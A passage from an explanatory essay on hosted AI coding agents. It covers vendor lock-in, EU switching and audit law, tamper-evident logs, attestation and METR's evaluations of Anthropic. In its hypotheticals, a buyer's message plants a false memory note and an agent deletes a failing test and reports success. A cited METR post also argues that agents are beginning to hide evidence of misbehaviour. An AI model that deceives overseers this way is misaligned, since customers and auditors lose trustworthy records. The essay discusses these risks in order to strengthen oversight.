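In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the Codex harness and the OpenAI model run inside AWS. Each agent has its own AWS identity, and the customer sets its permissions. The shop could let the refund agent read a test database but not the production one, and manage the agent's access alongside its staff's. The agent also logs each action, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026).

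OpenAI still develops the model and the harness, while Amazon operates the service. Before relying on the logs, a customer should find out whether the logs include readable instructions to subagents and whether whole sessions can be exported.

Amazon's December announcement included a similar preview for Claude, with Anthropic's harness running on a service that Amazon runs. Amazon also has its own harness, which AWS says works with models from OpenAI and Google, among others. *OpenAI te vende la infraestructura de Codex en caja cerrada* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that customers can change models mid-session without losing the context. This makes it much easier to leave OpenAI or Anthropic, but may make it harder to leave Amazon.

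| Arrangement | What the customer newly controls | What stays with a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's self-hosted sandbox | The machine, files and network rules; its own copy of tool results | Harness, model, transcript, skills and memory |
| Anthropic's tunnel | Access to private tools without opening the firewall | Harness, model and transcript, including the tools' answers |
| Anthropic's self-hosted service (private beta) | Harness, sandbox, passwords and session history | The model, and development of the harness |
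| OpenAI's Agents API with a self-hosted sandbox | The machine, files and network rules | Harness, model and session |
| The open-source Codex harness, run alone | Harness, sandbox and local logs | The model, and the keys to encrypted content |
| OpenAI's agents on AWS | Each agent's identity and permissions | OpenAI develops the model and harness; Amazon runs the service |

### Moving out after a year

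Suppose the shop has used a hosted agent for a year and wants to switch to another company's. The shop's code and tests are in its own repository, and it can reuse the container images it built (packaged copies of the software the agent needs), but the rest of the switch takes more work.

| What the shop has | Can it move? | Would losing it destroy evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, tests and review comments | Yes, they are already outside the vendor's service | – |
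| Container images | Yes, if the shop has its own copies | Perhaps, if someone needs to repeat an old test |
| Instructions and skills | The text can, but the new agent may respond to it differently | Yes, if the shop keeps no old versions |
| Agent memory | The notes can; their history may not | Yes |
| Stored credentials | Usually not; the shop issues new ones | No |
| Session logs | As an archive, but another harness probably can't resume them | Yes |
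| Encrypted reasoning, instructions and compacted history | Not in a usable form | Yes |
| Temporary files in the sandbox | Only if the shop copies them in time | Yes |

Credentials are the least serious loss. Customers can't retrieve secrets they have stored in Anthropic's vaults, for example, so the shop has to create new passwords for the helpdesk and other services. It should do that anyway and cancel the old ones.

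Copying instructions to a new agent takes a minute, but testing them takes much longer. The developer may have written "keep going until every test has run" because the old model tended to stop early. Given the same instruction, a more persistent model might repeat a slow test all night. Before switching vendors, the shop should test the new agent on some old tasks with known answers, including the refund for a late parcel.

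The agent's memory may contain a note that the support desk sometimes refunds €10 for late parcels. If the shop leaves that note behind, the next agent could repeat the old mistake. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the notes are files that customers can export. Anthropic also keeps earlier versions, and its *Using agent memory* says the service links each version to the session that wrote it.

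That history could matter in an investigation. Suppose a buyer's message tricked the agent into noting that refunds to a certain account need no check. The current file contains the false note, but the shop needs the version history to find the session that added it, and then that session's log to find the message. If the shop had exported only the current files, it couldn't trace the note back to the message.

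Customers can fetch the full event history of a session, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. People can still read the saved history after the shop changes vendor, even if no other agent can continue from it. If a colleague later asks why orders with no recorded payment get no refund, the history may show whether the developer approved that choice or the agent made it alone. It may also contain the shop's only copy of throwaway code.

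The shop can't answer these questions from an archive of encrypted text. It should therefore identify the unreadable parts while it still has an account and can ask the vendor for help. It should delete the old sessions only after checking that its archive is complete.

### The vendors' answer

The vendors reply that common standards already make switching easier. Both companies' services support MCP, so the shop could use the same order-lookup server with either, after setting up access again. Both also work with the sandbox providers Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal and Vercel, so a customer of any of these could change AI vendor and keep its sandbox provider. It would still have to replace the program that connects the sandbox to the harness.

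Anthropic has also tried to make its interfaces last. It compares them to an operating system's command for reading a file, which works the same way on a 1970s disk as on a modern drive. Stable interfaces should protect customers when Anthropic replaces its harness, but they are less useful to customers who leave, because a rival's service uses different commands.

The vendors also argue that a harness the customer maintains goes out of date, as Anthropic's own workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. OpenAI says new models often require changes to the harness. Its announcement quotes Ciridae, a customer whose score on an evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API, while waiting time fell by a factor of four. This is weak evidence of what other customers would gain, because OpenAI chose Ciridae for a product launch and the quotation doesn't explain what the evaluation measured.

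I think the argument is convincing against writing a harness from scratch, but less convincing against running an existing one. A customer can run Codex and install OpenAI's updates, or run Anthropic's harness in the private beta. A vendor's harness may also work better with the vendor's own models. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes the harness in its developer kit as "built correctly for OpenAI models". A customer who tests a rival's model in that harness may underestimate it.

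### The European Union's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. It applies to providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU.

The contract can't require more than two months' notice. After that, the provider normally has to complete the switch within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it justifies why 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge for switching, but only what the switch directly costs it. From that date it can't charge for switching. Leaving can still be expensive, because ordinary service fees and penalties for ending a contract early don't count as switching charges.

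The Act doesn't mention AI agents. It covers services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, and a service that starts a sandbox on request and runs a harness for many customers probably qualifies. Several exceptions could still limit what the shop gets:

- **Test versions:** The switching rules don't apply to a version offered for testing and evaluation for a limited time. The Agents API and Anthropic's Managed Agents are both in beta. But OpenAI advertises a "production-ready agent in a single API call", which would make it harder to argue that the service is only for testing.
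- **Custom services:** Some of the rules, including the ban on switching charges, don't apply to services built mainly for one customer. Standard agent services don't fit that description.
- **Trade secrets:** The customer's right to export data excludes material protected as the provider's trade secret or intellectual property. A vendor might use this to withhold a model's reasoning. It would have a weaker case for withholding subagent instructions based on the shop's own request and code.

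The Act also sets a lower standard for agent services than for basic infrastructure, such as rented machines. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of other services must mainly offer open interfaces and exportable data. The shop could therefore demand its logs in a format that software can read, but not a new agent that follows its old instructions equally well.

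Leaving also limits how long the shop has to save evidence. The same law that helps it leave requires the vendor to erase the shop's exportable data once the retrieval period ends, unless they have agreed on a later date. That data may include session logs, which the shop would lose if it had not downloaded them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom services and smaller providers, but mainly for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI launched their managed services after that date. Financial regulation sets further exit requirements for banks.

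### How much switching costs

The evidence on the cost of leaving an agent service is analysts' opinion, not measurement. Amit Kumar Jena of the company Kanerika warned in InfoWorld, as relayed by TIC's en la Web, that moving becomes much more expensive when OpenAI controls the model, context, tools, harness and sandbox. The warning is plausible but includes no figure in hours or money. TIC's en la Web sensibly advises customers to estimate both the time they save at the start and the cost of leaving after six months.

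Whether a customer saves time by running its own harness may depend on the customer's size. In an invented example, suppose it takes 80 hours to move one application from a hosted service to another vendor, but only 20 hours if the customer runs its own harness. The web shop, which has one application, would save 60 hours per move. If the harness takes five hours a month to maintain, or 60 hours a year, the shop would have to change vendor every year to break even.

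A bank with 50 such applications would save 3,000 hours per move. One shared harness that takes 600 hours a year to maintain would therefore save time on average if the yearly chance of a move is above 20%. It may be worth having at lower odds too, because a bank that can credibly threaten to leave has a stronger negotiating position.

The shop is probably better off using a hosted agent and regularly downloading the agent's logs and memory. The download doesn't make a new agent easier to set up, but it preserves the readable evidence at a small fraction of the cost of running a harness.

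## Whether auditors and authorities can inspect

The web shop's downloaded session logs contain only what the vendor recorded. If the harness missed an event, or somebody changed an entry before the download, the shop's copy has the same fault. Suppose the shop's customer list turns up for sale and the owner suspects that a hosted agent leaked it, but the log shows no upload. Somebody would have to examine the vendor's own systems, such as its network records, to find out whether the agent uploaded the list.

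The inspector might be an auditor hired by the shop, a public authority, or an independent evaluator that the vendor has let in. These three have very different powers.

| Outsider | What it can demand | What it needs the vendor's consent for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the customer | Whatever the customer's contract allows, and in the EU, evidence of how the vendor handles personal data for the customer | Anything else, such as the harness's code or the keys to encrypted entries |
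| Public authority | Whatever the law it enforces entitles it to see | Anything outside that law |
| Evaluator admitted by the vendor | Only what its agreement with the vendor promises | Access to staff, systems and data, and sometimes publication |

### The shop's own auditor

An auditor has no more rights than the client who hires them, and a small shop has usually accepted the vendor's standard terms. European privacy law strengthens the shop's position somewhat. If the agent works with buyers' names and addresses on a business account, the vendor normally counts as a "processor", a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then requires the contract to let the shop, or an auditor it appoints, audit and inspect the vendor.

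This right applies to ordinary coding agents too, but it covers how personal data is handled, not the quality of the code. A vendor with many thousands of customers can't receive an inspector from each one, so it will usually offer a report by its own auditor.

### What a SOC 2 report attests

The report is often a SOC 2, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor hires an accounting firm to examine its controls (the procedures and technical measures that protect customers' systems and data). Every SOC 2 covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

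In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures, so it is much more informative than the badge on the vendor's website.

An auditor who checks a sample of records is likely to discover that employees routinely ignore a control, but unlikely to find the one employee who looked at the shop's customer list. Suppose a vendor's employees need a manager's approval each time they open a customer's session, and they open 10,000 sessions in a year. The auditor picks 25 and asks for the approvals. If a tenth of the 10,000 sessions had no approval, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 20 had no approval, the auditor has about a 95% chance of missing them all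 (0.998²⁵).

The auditor doesn't reconstruct the shop's session, so the report can't show whether the agent uploaded anything. It also doesn't show that the agent writes correct code. It covers resistance to prompt injection only if the vendor has included a control for that, and the auditor tests the control, not every possible attack. The vendor chooses which of its services the report covers, so the shop should check that a recently launched agent service is included. Cloud companies that the vendor relies on may have separate reports.

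### Audit rights and exit plans for banks

Banks, insurers and payment companies in the EU have a stronger position under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. The strictest terms apply to technology services that support a "critical or important function". This is roughly a function whose failure would seriously harm the company's finances, services or compliance with its licence.

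For these services, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. A bank that wants to examine a shared sandbox service may therefore not get unrestricted access.

Article 28 also requires the bank to have and test an exit plan for such a service. The contract must set a transition period during which the vendor keeps the service running. This goes further than the Data Act's right to switch, because the bank has to prepare before it wants to leave.

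A bank's coding agent can still fall outside the strictest rules. If developers use the agent to draft code and could carry on without it, the bank may reasonably decide that it doesn't support a critical function. That decision would be much harder to defend if the agent could change the payment system overnight. Either way, the contract must cover some basic terms, such as where the vendor processes data and how the bank gets it back if the vendor goes bankrupt.

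European supervisors can also directly inspect technology companies that they have designated as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The web shop isn't a financial company, so it gets no rights from DORA.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules on logs and human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

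| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | It gives an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
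| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

Because of the words "under its control", a customer of a hosted service may have little to keep if the vendor holds the session log and the customer never downloads it. An authority would then have to ask the vendor for the log.

None of these five articles applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start applying to many such systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The new dates, as set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, depend on the kind of system:

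- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) blame late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that check compliance.

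Ordinary coding agents will remain outside these rules after both dates, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and fixing a shop's refund code isn't one of the listed purposes. If an agent writes part of a high-risk recruitment system, the logging duty covers how that system handles applicants, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the session in which the agent wrote the code.

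A customer can bring an agent within the rules by using it for a high-risk purpose. Suppose the shop's owner has a coding agent rank 40 applicants for a warehouse job. Selecting job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses, and under Article 25, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Once the rules apply, that one prompt could give the owner legal duties that the developer would not take on by having the same agent rewrite the whole checkout.

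The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents about general-purpose models and test the models themselves. The office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its larger enforcement role among the recent changes. These powers are meant for checking a model's compliance and wider risks, and a customer can't use them to have a particular session examined.

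If the customer list has leaked, a data protection authority is more likely to be able to inspect. Under the GDPR, it can order the vendor to hand over information and gain access to the vendor's premises and equipment, even though a coding agent isn't a high-risk system. The shop normally has to report such a leak to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it.

### A log that shows alterations

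An inspector with the legal right to see the log still needs a way to check that nobody has edited it. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed linking records so that later changes could be detected. Their method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed size. The same data always gives the same number, and even a small change to the data gives a different one.

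In a log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new event:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new event, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, gives numbers of up to 78 digits, but a toy version with three digits is enough to show the principle. In the toy version, each event has a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

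| Entry | Event | Event's number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the refund file | 214 | 7 × 0 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| 2 | Agent deletes the late-parcel test | 587 | 7 × 214 + 587 = 2,085 | 085 |
| 3 | Agent reports success | 306 | 7 × 85 + 306 = 901 | 901 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Agent runs the late-parcel test", its number becomes 431. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 214 + 431 = 1,929, so the hash should be 929, but the log has 085. If the forger replaces 085 with 929, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 7 × 929 + 306 = 6,809. That hash should be 809, but the log has 901.

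The forger can replace that hash as well, which makes the whole log consistent again. The shop can catch this only if it saved the number 901 when the run ended. The vendor could automatically send the last hash to the customer after every run, or publish it. Starting in 1995, Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week, so a forger would also have had to change the printed copies.

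The toy function is easy to cheat. A forger who has changed entry 2 could also change entry 3 to an event with the number 398, which gives 6,901 and restores the final hash of 901. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent uploaded the customer list and the harness missed it, every hash in the log would still be correct. The hashes would also be correct if an entry was false when it was written. Hashing an encrypted instruction to a subagent proves that the text hasn't changed, but doesn't make it readable.

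The agent itself may interfere with the record. METR's *Updates* summarises an October 2026 post in which METR argues that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. A hash chain would expose an agent's edits to old entries if someone else held the last hash. To stop the agent from suppressing new entries, the vendor has to keep the logging software out of its reach.

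Customers who host their own sandbox can catch some omissions in the vendor's transcript by comparing it with their own record, which they can't do if their code runs in the vendor's sandbox.

### Proof of which software ran

The shop would have more reason to think the log complete if it knew which software had produced it, and if outside experts had examined that software. Attestation can provide the first part. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute: A new frontier for AI privacy in the cloud* (2024) explains the design, which works roughly like this:

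1. Apple adds a hash of each version of the server software to a public log that it can extend but not rewrite unnoticed. It also publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. When a server starts, its hardware calculates the hash of the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log.
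4. If both are in order, the iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

If Apple secretly loaded a different version, that version's hash would be missing from the log and the iPhone would send no data. Apple could add the secret version to the log, but then researchers could see the entry and ask for the software. The public log therefore makes it hard for Apple to show researchers one program and run another for a particular user.

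The iPhone can check which software is running, but not how good that software is. The signature is valid even if the published version contains a bug, so somebody still has to find the bug. Users also have to trust the hardware, which Apple designs itself.

Attestation has failed on other companies' hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected computing features in Intel and AMD processors. By attaching a cheap device to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys and could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server. Most hackers don't have that access, but the company running the server does, and attestation was supposed to remove the need to trust that company's statements.

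Apple also designed the system for privacy, so a server deletes a user's data after answering and has no general-purpose logging. An auditor investigating a request from last month would find almost nothing. For such an audit, a vendor of coding agents would have to keep a session log and combine it with attestation. The shop could then verify that a known version of the harness wrote the log and that nobody has changed it since.

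Even that wouldn't rule out the upload, because the agent might run a test program that sends the customer list to an outside address and then prints "all tests passed". A harness that records only commands and their output would produce an accurate log with no sign of the leak. The attested software would also have to record network traffic to catch it. None of these records would reveal that a buyer with a late parcel gets €10 too much.

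### METR inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator that the vendor lets in may see things that neither a SOC 2 auditor nor a customer would. The most detailed public example is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and didn't cover customers' sessions, but the work shows how much a vendor may let an outsider see and how much of that the outsider can publish.

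According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

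METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One index of test scores gave 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August, where the company said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using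 figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The small difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report couldn't have known how close the internal estimate was to 2.

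However, the public can't check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

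Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But a vendor could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell. They have to rely on METR, which had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, so it wouldn't depend on Anthropic's consent.

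### How the terms of access changed

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic kept more control over what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check it against the underlying data.

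Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a different arrangement five days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

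The November assessment was less open than this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had begun that work in August, which may explain the difference. The next assessments will be a better test of the new terms. Protecting customer data is sensible, but it means that METR might find a fault in the hosted service and be unable to publish the details the web shop would need to recognise that it was affected.

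METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. These tests are closer to what customers of a hosted agent need, although they covered the companies' internal agents.

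Even so, access that depends on a company's consent has weaknesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Its criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but doesn't show what it would do if it risked losing access.

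Evaluators can depend on the vendor for money too. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and pays for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, and that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators may see or must report. Anthropic agreed that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but said neither was available.

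### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company still needs employees to explain where the important data is and what it means. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

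The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

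Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something the company's rules forbid. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to judge. Whoever is right, the dispute could lead other employees to tell METR less, since that is safest for their jobs if they don't know exactly what they may share.

A company could reduce this problem by writing down what staff may share with an evaluator and having someone outside the company settle disputes. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This is a good start, but it leaves Anthropic to decide what happens when an employee shares too much.

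### Evaluators in every laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require evaluators inside leading AI companies. In September 2026 he called on each company to admit them voluntarily, citing the supervisors who work inside large banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would make these evaluators compulsory, along with risk assessments and outside testing. Under this legislation, the government could also block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

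David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to its advantage, for instance through rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

That risk is real, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their arrangement, and few newcomers could match that. But the objection seems stronger against rules that let the government stop or delay training than against resident evaluators alone. A law could set up a fund to pay evaluators, require companies to contribute according to their size, and exempt small developers.

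A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, because their authority comes from the law. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement lacks this protection. Resident evaluators would need it, along with a legal right to the evidence and limits on what the company can redact. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

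Amodei's proposal targets dangerous models, so it might not help the shop find out what happened to its customer list. To help with that, evaluators would also have to check the hosted service, including whether its logs record every outgoing connection and whether customers can read those logs.
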